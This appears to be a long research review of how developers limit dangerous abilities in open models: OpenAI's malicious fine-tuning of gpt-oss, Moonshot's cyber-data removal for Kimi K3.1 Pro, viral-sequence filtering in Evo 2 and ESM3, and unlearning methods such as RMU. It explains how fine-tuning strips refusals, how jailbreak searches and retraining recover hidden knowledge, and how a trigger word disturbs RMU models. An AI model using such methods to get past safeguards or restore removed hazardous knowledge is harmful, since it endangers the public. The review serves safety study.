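OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model. The card gives no figure for how much text the filters removed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

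OpenAI then trained the models to refuse forbidden requests, using a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the company's safety policies and reasons about them before answering. It also trained the models to put the system operator's instructions above the user's, so that a business could set limits for its customers. The finished models handled forbidden requests about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models at the time.

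### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers had often estimated the danger of an open-weight model by counting how many unsafe requests the released version refuses. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that an attacker can change the model first. So before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, they tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

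OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions, in which players exploit deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden text. OpenAI released neither version.

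For comparison, the researchers tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a stronger hosted model from OpenAI. In biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 on one, by a single point, and did worse on the others. In outside tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The additional cyber training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints, and most of gpt-oss's failures came from poor planning and tool use rather than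 a lack of security knowledge.

OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", its threshold for models that could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach High either. The study also found that other open models already came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so publishing it would add only a little to what anyone could download. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

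Outside experts reviewed the method before publication and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, since the researchers did not fine-tune the other models. The estimate of gpt-oss's maximum ability may be too low, because the training sets were small and the tools were simple. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging releases only by how much each one adds. A series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to add much.

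### What the study shows about the filter

The study is strong evidence that refusal training in an open model blocks an ability without removing it. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to use the browser, so the training mainly exposed what the model already knew or could look up.

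The evidence on filtering is much weaker. The researchers compared gpt-oss, which was trained with some biology data filtered out, with o4-mini, which had no such filtering and scored about the same on general benchmarks. If the filtering had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology when neither model refused. It did about as well, so the filtering seems to have had no substantial effect.

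This tests the effect of halving some datasets, a mild form of data exclusion. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them will still be exposed to most of the facts. The comparison may not capture the effect of the CBRN filters at all, because OpenAI had built them for GPT-4o and could have used them on o4-mini's training data too.

The researchers also did not try to restore the filtered knowledge by training the model on the removed documents, which they acknowledge might have increased its abilities further. We therefore know that OpenAI could remove the refusals with little loss of general ability, but we don't know how much knowledge the filters kept out of the weights or what it would take to restore it.

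The reassuring conclusion about gpt-oss applies to a model from 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rates a newer model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI offers that model as a hosted service with stronger safeguards. A worst-case study of an open model with similar skills could hardly reach the same conclusion.

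Since gpt-oss, OpenAI has openly released little that would test its approach again. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of the same models fine-tuned to classify content according to a written policy, which other companies can run themselves. The new models OpenAI listed between late September and early November 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Images 2.6, were all hosted products.

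### Kimi K3 as a baseline

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and later published the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the lag behind the best closed American models had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions neither a filter for cyber data nor safeguards against misuse.

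The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3's cyber skills before its weights were published. In their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of V8 exploits, and GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24%. In Anthropic's results on the same test, Opus 4.8 captured 40% of the flags and Opus 5 captured 70%, but the comparison is rough because the test set-ups may have differed. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, the final step of a full exploit, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

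Kimi K3 did somewhat better on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Opus 5 completed in 8 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in these tests, so refusals do not explain its low ExploitBench score. The model was probably not capable enough to finish an exploit of this kind. The tests were preliminary and covered few tasks, so better tools or more attempts might have revealed more capability.

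### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API in October and had published the weights by November 5, the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The company had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

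Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" with substantially more computation spent on post-training. The pretrained base therefore predates this release, and nothing in the company's description suggests that Moonshot pretrained it again on filtered text. Without this context, "training corpus" could suggest that Moonshot had filtered the model's pretraining text.

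*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's cyber section more precisely. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as post-training grew. The company traced this to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security-related text in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model typically reads a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents. For the open release, Moonshot removed security data from both stages.

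It isn't clear whether Moonshot started the new training from the finished Kimi K3 or from a copy saved before K3's mid-training. Only the finished model had been trained on the security text used in that stage. Either way, the new model would have kept whatever K3 had learned about computer security in pretraining.

K3.1 Pro differs from the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered text. Moonshot limited how much more the model would learn about attacking software but did not remove anything it had already learned.

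### A sixth of the gain

Moonshot measured the result on an in-house test of recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to Maier, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run arbitrary code with the usual defences switched on. Moonshot also tested a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal. Constantin reports these scores, to which the last column adds a possible number of solved tasks:

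| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the data removal, further training raised the score by 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 percentage points. The removal lowered the final score by 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 points. The share of the gain that it prevented is

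$$\frac{90.5 - 81.0}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 0.17$$

or about a sixth. The released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

This fraction may understate the effect, because a model that gets three attempts at each task has little room to improve above 90%. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts succeed independently with probability $p$. The share of tasks solved within three attempts is then

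$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^3$$

Solving for $p$ gives 12.6% for Kimi K3, 42.5% for the released model and 54.4% for the version without the data removal. On this scale, the removal prevented 11.9 points of a 41.8-point gain, or 28%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so 28% is only an illustration, but it shows that "a sixth" depends on how Moonshot scored the test.

A more serious doubt is that the effect of the data removal measured in the table's last column could be chance. All four percentages are exactly what a test with 21 tasks, or a multiple such as 42 or 63, would produce. With 21 tasks, the effect would be a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance. With 63, the difference would be six, and chance could still explain it. The rise from Kimi K3's score is much too large to dismiss as chance.

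The comparison is still more informative than anything Anthropic has published about leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5, because Moonshot tested its model with and without the data removal.

The remaining gain of 47.7 points has at least three possible explanations. General coding practice may have taught the model to plan and carry out long tasks, as Anthropic believes happened with its own models. It may also have helped K3.1 Pro use security knowledge that K3 had acquired in pretraining. Finally, the filter may have missed some security data, since many programming exercises involve the same errors that attackers exploit. Moonshot's scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and all three could be true.

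Maier concludes that the model's hacking ability emerged from broad coding data without anyone deliberately training for it. This is a fair reading of the gain that remained after the data was removed, but it fits the other version less well, because that version was trained on security tasks in reinforcement learning.

The in-house test also seems much easier than ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks by running arbitrary code, but did so on none of the 41 V8 vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% therefore doesn't mean it could exploit four fifths of the flaws in a modern browser. K3's scores of 33.3% on the in-house test and 32% on ExploitBench are similar only by coincidence, since ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress.

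### Moonshot's rule for open releases

Moonshot says it wants to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. It adds that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on some AI tools for making malware and finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have had such rules in mind, but it must have decided to filter the training data well before the proposal came out.

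Moonshot judges K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. According to Maier, the company places it behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's test, it also scored below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival. Without the data removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, so the removal may have kept the release from advancing what open models can do. But if the test has only 21 tasks, the two models' scores differ by just one task, with or without the removal.

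DeepSeek's open model scored higher, which supports Moonshot's claim that it did not push the limit. But it also makes the restriction less useful, because an attacker who wants the strongest open model for writing exploits can download DeepSeek's instead. Restraint by one developer has the most effect when its model would otherwise be clearly the best available.

The comparison with proprietary models is also weak because their full cyber ability is mostly behind safeguards like those on Fable 5, while someone who runs K3.1 Pro on private hardware faces no such barrier. A somewhat weaker open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one. Judging how much a release adds would require comparing it with what attackers can actually get from the closed models, not with scores measured with the safeguards off.

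A relative rule also sets no fixed limit, so as other companies' models improve, Moonshot could publish models with steadily stronger cyber abilities while staying a few months behind. OpenAI's researchers warned about this gradual escalation in 2025. According to Maier, Moonshot wants capabilities to spread gradually. A delay of a few months gives defenders time to use the stronger closed models to fix flaws, though it may not be enough if they act slowly.

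### Restoring the missing skill

Moonshot has not reported what it would cost to bring K3.1 Pro up to the level of the version trained without the data removal. The cost is probably modest compared with training the model, for the same reasons as with Opus 5. Unlike with Opus 5, nobody would have to steal the weights first. The main expense would be the hardware for training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

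Moonshot has both versions of the model, so it could measure the recovered share, $R(b)$, but it would need a larger or harder test. The denominator of $R(b)$ is the gap between the two versions' scores, here 9.5 points. If that gap consists of two tasks, a single lucky success would change $R(b)$ by 0.5.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Moonshot released the weights of only one version. They could still run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and the simulated networks and compare its results with Kimi K3's from the joint assessment. No independent test of K3.1 Pro's cyber skills appears to have come out in the month after Moonshot published the weights, which would leave Moonshot's own test as the only public measurement of how well the model can attack software.

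## Evo 2 and ESM3: biological models trained without viral sequences

OpenAI and Moonshot had to judge which of their documents and training tasks were dangerous. Developers of biological sequence models should have an easier job, because many of their training records name the organism that a sequence came from. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and the company EvolutionaryScale have used such labels to exclude viral sequences from the training data of models that anyone can download. Arc's model is Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, and EvolutionaryScale's is the open version of its protein model, ESM3.

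### Models that read DNA and proteins

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides. Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide in a stretch of DNA, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. It was trained on about 9 trillion nucleotides from bacteria, plants, animals and other life. Evolution tends to weed out harmful changes, so a mutation to which the model assigns a very low probability is more likely to cause disease. The model can also generate new DNA. According to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the model first appeared with a preprint in February 2025, and the paper was published in Nature in 2026.

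ESM3 models proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acids. In training, the algorithm hides some of a protein's amino acids and the model predicts them from the rest. The model also learns to fill in gaps in the protein's three-dimensional structure and in keywords describing its function, so a user can supply part of a structure and ask for a protein that fits it. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how the developers used the model to design a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. The ESM3 paper appeared in Science in 2025.

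Neither model holds a conversation, so the usual refusal training does not apply. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says the scientists ensured that Evo 2 "would not return productive answers" to queries about the excluded pathogens. According to Arc's later article, the model still produces sequences in response rather than refusing, but they are "effectively random" for proteins from disease-causing viruses.

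These models also have no search tool, so by themselves they can't look up what a filter removed.

### What the developers left out

Arc excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi), citing safety. The launch announcement describes the excluded group as "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which would also cover many bacteria. But the later article and a comparison by NVIDIA, Arc's partner on the project, mention only viruses. NVIDIA's comparison lists the same exclusion for the first Evo model, which was trained only on the genomes of bacteria and their viruses.

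Arc kept phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in Evo 2's training data because doctors may be able to use them against antibiotic-resistant infections. Arc's researchers later adapted Evo 2 to design phage genomes and tested 285 of its designs. Sixteen multiplied and inhibited the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Excluding all viruses from the training data would probably have made this much harder.

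EvolutionaryScale's filter was more complicated because most of ESM3's natural sequences come from large collections of environmental samples, such as soil and seawater. The source organism is often unknown, so labels alone could not identify the viral sequences. According to the supplement to the ESM3 paper in Science, the developers first made two lists from UniProt, a well-labeled public protein database. One contained about 4 million viral proteins whose close matches were almost all other viral proteins. The other covered organisms on the US government's Select Agents and Toxins List and added 147,000 non-viral and 40,000 viral sequences.

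The developers then searched all the training databases for sequences similar to any on either list and removed all 10.6 million matches, about two and a half times as many sequences as the lists contained. These were only about 0.4% of the natural proteins in the training data, a far smaller share than O'Brien and colleagues' text filters discarded.

EvolutionaryScale also removed 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords that describe what a protein does, or 14%, because of their links to viruses or toxins. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, published with the open model, mentions both this step and the sequence filter. Removing the keywords prevents users from naming a viral function in a prompt, but this would do little if the weights still contained information about the proteins and users described them another way. The sequence filter is meant to keep that information out of the weights.

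Before releasing ESM3, EvolutionaryScale gave outside scientists the model and a report on its risks. The scientists all agreed that the benefits of releasing the model greatly outweighed the potential risks.

### Scores with and without viruses

A common way to test what a sequence model knows is its perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each hidden or upcoming letter. If the model gives the correct letters the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, then

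$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

A protein model that assigns equal probability to all 20 amino acids has a perplexity of 20, and one that always assigns probability 1 to the correct amino acid has a perplexity of 1. A DNA model that assigns equal probability to all four bases has a perplexity of 4.

Arc checked that leaving out viruses made Evo 2 worse at predicting human viral sequences and at later tasks that depend on those predictions. But without a comparison, high perplexity on viruses is weak evidence that they were excluded from training. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a median perplexity of 3.2 on cellular proteins and 15.3 on viral ones for a 600-million-parameter version of ESMC, a newer relative of ESM3, even though that model had trained on viral sequences. It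 may have learned little from them because cellular proteins outnumber viral ones by about 119 to 1 in the database the researchers counted, and because viruses evolve under different pressures.

EvolutionaryScale made the more informative comparison by training a second model with the same amount of computation but without the filter, and giving both models the same two tests. In the first, the models ranked mutations by how much each would impair a protein, and the developers calculated how well the rankings correlated with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship. In the second, the models predicted the structures of viral proteins, scored from 0 to 1.

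| Test | Without the filter | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations in viral proteins (28 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Ranking mutations in other proteins (189 datasets) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A score of 0.17 is about the same as that of BLOSUM62, a general table of how readily one amino acid replaces another during evolution, which has no information about particular protein families. The filter therefore removed the unfiltered model's whole advantage over the table on this test, with almost no loss of performance on other proteins. Few of the text filters have come close to removing a capability this completely with so little effect on the rest of the model.

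However, the unfiltered model had little viral capability to remove. It was already far worse at viral proteins than at others, and on the viral datasets it did worse than EVMutation, an older statistical method that compares a protein with its known relatives.

### What related sequences still teach

On structure prediction, by contrast, ESM3-open scored only 0.04 points below the unfiltered model, even though the developers had removed the tested structures from its training data and the unfiltered model had presumably trained on them. Viral proteins fold according to the same physics as other proteins, so a model trained on many cellular proteins can apply much of what it learned to viral ones. The supplement concludes that the model has "essentially no information" about how the tested viral families evolve. This seems fair for the mutation test, but it doesn't mean that the model has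 no useful information about viral proteins.

Deleting a sequence from the training data removes little knowledge if its relatives remain, as a test by Bigot and colleagues shows. They gave the 600-million-parameter ESMC model 1,723 cellular proteins that had entered the database only after the model was finished. The model had been trained on similar proteins, and its median perplexity on the new ones was 5.3, much closer to the 3.2 for older cellular proteins than to the 15.3 for viral ones.

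Some viral proteins have relatives in cells. Retroviruses copy their RNA into DNA with the enzyme reverse transcriptase, and similar enzymes occur in stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in plant and animal genomes. Removing every such relative from the training data would damage a model's knowledge of ordinary genomes. EvolutionaryScale built its viral list from proteins that resemble almost nothing outside viruses, which protected the cellular data but probably left some shared material in place.

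Larger models may learn more about viral proteins from these cellular relatives. Bigot and colleagues measured the share of human viral proteins that ESMC could model about as well as cellular ones, which they defined as a perplexity below 5. The share rose from about 5% in the 300-million-parameter version to about 17% in the 6-billion-parameter version, and retroviruses were among the families that gained most. These models had trained on viruses, so the gain does not come from cellular relatives alone. But it is consistent with the results of Maiwald and colleagues, whose protein models trained on filtered data also got better at modeling the excluded sequences as model size increased.

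The labels make it easier to decide what to remove, but they do not separate knowledge about viruses from knowledge about the rest of biology. The exclusion can also be undone. Later robustness studies, including one by Scale AI and several research groups, found that harmful knowledge may persist in such models despite filtering and that others can recover it.

### The cost to virology and vaccine research

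Researchers who defend the public against viruses use the same predictions that the filter weakens. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus, and the adapted model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other groups used ESM models to improve antibodies against the virus. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two more projects, both based on ESM2, the generation before ESM3. One predicts which parts of the spike protein are likely to change, and the other uses past variants to estimate how such changes affect the virus's spread.

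Vaccine developers want to know which mutations a virus can tolerate, because a vaccine has to keep working as the virus changes. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous would want the same information, so filtering viral sequences out of the training data affects both.

Virologists probably didn't lose much from the filtering of ESM3-open's training data, at least on the tasks that EvolutionaryScale measured. They could still use ESM2, which was already public and had trained on viral proteins, or EVMutation, which did better than either version of ESM3 on viral mutations. For the same reason, the filter can't have reduced the danger by much at the time. Both the loss to virologists and the reduction in danger would be larger for a model that was clearly better at viruses than anything else available.

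EvolutionaryScale left viral sequences out of the training data for the ESM3 model it gave away, but kept them in the data for its other ESM3 models, the largest of which has 98 billion parameters. It offered ESM3 to researchers as a hosted service, and could choose who used the models trained on viruses. This resembles the arrangement O'Brien suggested for text models.

### Newer models

The two developers have since taken different approaches. When Arc trained Evo 2, it kept the exclusion it had used for Evo. In its article on the Nature publication, Arc presents the exclusion as one of the model's safety measures and says that biosafety will need further work as later versions become more capable.

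EvolutionaryScale excluded viral sequences from the training data for ESM3-open but included them for the newer ESMC models, even though the largest of these has 6 billion parameters, more than four times as many as ESM3-open. Of the ESM models that Bigot and colleagues studied, only ESM3-open was trained without viral sequences. The research organisation Biohub has since taken over the ESM line. According to Biohub's model card for the largest version, *ESMC 6B*, a safety team assesses the organisation's models before release, and these assessments informed the decision to publish the weights.

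ESMC and ESM3 have different purposes, which may have influenced that decision. Scientists mostly use ESMC to turn a protein into a list of numbers that other programs can analyse, while ESM3 generates new proteins. Still, ESM3-open's precautionary filter did not become a standard that later open models had to meet.

### Controlling access to the data

Leaving viral sequences out of one model's training data doesn't keep them out of other models. The sequences that Arc and EvolutionaryScale excluded are still in public databases, and EvolutionaryScale itself trained its ESMC models on viral sequences. This is the main argument for controlling access to the most sensitive biological data. A database would keep most records open but release the sensitive ones only to researchers who had shown who they were and why they needed them. This trusted access to training data would let a vaccine laboratory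 train or adapt a model for its own work, which it couldn't easily do if the data were deleted.

Such controls would come too late for many sequences, because people have already copied them and, as with published weights, nobody can recall the copies. They could do more for data that do not exist yet, such as new measurements of how mutations change a virus's behaviour. The Select Agents list might be a place to start, since US guidance already recommends it to companies that screen synthetic DNA orders. However, the list covers whole organisms and toxins, and does little to identify which facts about them are the most dangerous.

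*The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) uses Evo 2 as its example in arguing for oversight before a new biological model becomes widely available. Removing viral genomes made Evo 2 worse at human viruses, which the essay takes as evidence that a model's capabilities depend on its training data. It concludes that evaluators should also consider what a model could plausibly do with additional data. A low score on human viruses at release would not be enough to assess an open model such as Evo 2.

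The essay also points out that when a company or a state trains a model on sequences nobody else can see, outsiders can't easily judge what the model can do. Arc published Evo 2's training data, so anyone can check which viruses are missing. A controlled database would need to admit independent evaluators as well as virologists, or models trained on the restricted data would be harder to assess.

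## Unlearning: hiding knowledge or erasing it

Arc and EvolutionaryScale decided which data to exclude before they trained their models. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to pay to retrain it without the relevant data. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the developer adjusts the trained weights until the model behaves as if it had never seen that data.

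Early interest in unlearning came from privacy law. When a person asks a company to delete their records, the company wants a model equivalent to one trained without those records. For dangerous capabilities, researchers use a looser set-up, which Lee and colleagues describe. The developer collects a *forget set*, with examples of the unwanted material, and a *retain set*, with examples of what the model should still be able to do. Neither has to come from the original training data. Ideally, unlearning makes the trained model match what they call an oracle, a model trained from scratch on the same data with everything directly related to the unwanted ability filtered out.

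The simplest methods work on the model's outputs. *Gradient difference* trains the model to make the correct next token less likely on the forget set, while ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage. *Maximum entropy* trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens whenever it reads forget text. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the activations inside the model instead. It became a standard method, and several of the studies already discussed used it for comparison.

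### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, start with two copies of the trained model. One stays frozen as a reference, and they fine-tune the other. They pick a layer partway through the network and draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, which stays the same throughout training. On forget text, the training pushes the activations at that layer towards a large multiple of this direction:

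$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

$x_f$ is a passage from the forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations at token $t$ in the copy being trained, and $c$ sets how far training pushes those activations. The double bars denote the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

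On retain text, the training keeps the activations close to those of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The algorithm minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where a larger $\lambda$ protects general ability more and forgets less.

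An invented example with two activations instead of thousands shows the effect. Let $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$. Suppose the word "plasmid" originally produces the activations $(1, 2)$. Its forget loss is $(1-6)^2 + (2-8)^2 = 61$, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards $(6, 8)$. Training also moves the activations for every other word in the forget text towards that target. The later layers, trained on varied activations of modest size, now receive nearly the same oversized signal for every word and can extract little information from it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes the intended result as scrambled activations on hazardous data and unchanged ones elsewhere.

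Li and colleagues took the biology forget set from research papers and the cybersecurity forget set from documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They also tried retain sets closer to the forbidden subjects, but training on these tended to restore the unwanted knowledge. The method changes weights in only three layers, which saves memory and makes it practical for fairly large models.

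### WMDP and the first results

To score the method, Li and colleagues created WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers later used the biology questions to test filtering. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public test of how to build weapons would be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that comes before the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. For example, one group of questions covers general methods for reconstructing viruses.

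The experts removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues privately tested a model on these before and after unlearning, and both times it scored about the same as on the public biology questions. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for the removed ones, at least for testing multiple-choice knowledge.

They applied RMU to three open models to unlearn biology and cybersecurity. They did not include chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. MMLU is a broad exam in the same four-option format, and random guessing scores 25% on every test in the table.

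| Model | Biology questions: before → after | Cyber questions: before → after | MMLU: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU removed more than 80% of each model's above-chance score in biology and lowered its MMLU score by one or two points. By the same kind of calculation, Anthropic's pretraining filter removed a third. On ordinary test scores alone, unlearning looks like the better method.

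The average loss on MMLU was small, but scores fell a great deal in introductory virology and computer security, which are close to the removed knowledge. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up. RMU can also disturb answers to harmless questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single word from the forget set in an otherwise ordinary question is enough to make RMU models misbehave. The paper compares the word to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on.

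The biology scores after unlearning are suspiciously low, because a model that lacked only the knowledge could still score above 31% by picking the longest option. Scores near chance suggest that RMU disrupts the model's processing of the question as well as its recall of the answer.

Li and colleagues then tried to recover the knowledge. They trained linear probes on the activations of every layer to pick the right option, but the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak on two prompts. The search jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours on one AI chip.

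The Center for AI Safety wrote on its web page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". The page described CUT, the method in the benchmark's first release. Li and colleagues are more careful in the paper on RMU, writing that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers. They therefore also tested RMU against fine-tuning, although they did not design it to withstand that attack. A company that hosts its own model can apply unlearning just before it offers the model to users. For open models, the researchers left protection against relearning to future work.

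### Recovering facts that nobody retaught

Probes and jailbreaks can fail to reveal knowledge that is still in the weights. A probe reads only what the model computes on a given question, and if an early layer scrambles that computation, the knowledge stored in later layers never appears in the activations. Deeb and Roger's retraining test avoids this problem by changing the weights.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and unlearned facts using gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts, which the model knew from pretraining, came from three sources: the years of major 20th-century events, a set of MMLU categories chosen to share little information, and a version of WMDP without questions that draw on the same facts. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by at most 5%.

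Next, they retrained each unlearned model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method that only blocked one format would not pass.

In this test, retraining restored at least 88% of the accuracy for every method and every set of pretrained facts. Since the retrained facts do not help anyone guess the tested ones, the retraining taught the model to answer such questions in general, which undid a general tendency to fail at them.

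As a control, the researchers invented people with random birth years, which could not have been in the model's weights. They trained an ordinary model on some of these people, and its accuracy on the others reached at most 31.2%, so the retraining itself adds little.

They also built the opposite case, a model known to be hiding facts. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the first half, where the facts were stored, unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was still 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back up to 83%. The test can therefore find hidden facts even when the model has learned to hide only some people's birthdays.

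RMU failed to erase the historical dates even when it badly damaged the model, so the need to protect general ability probably doesn't explain why the methods failed. Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the retained material had dropped to 25%, but the model still recovered most of the dates after retraining.

The researchers found it easier to remove invented birthdays that they had recently fine-tuned into an ordinary model. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, and guessing would account for much of that. Many studies of unlearning use newly taught facts like these because they are easy to control. Their results may greatly overstate how thoroughly a method would remove knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters for weapons.

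Passing the test would not prove that a method erases knowledge, because the method could hide each fact in a different way, so that uncovering some would not help recover the rest. Failing it, as all the methods did on pretrained facts, is much stronger evidence of hiding than passing would be of erasure. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, and it's hard to divide a skill such as programming into independent parts.

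### What 2025 and 2026 changed

These results are from 2024, and newer methods resist retraining better. Many were designed specifically to do so, and researchers now often test their own methods with retraining attacks before publishing.

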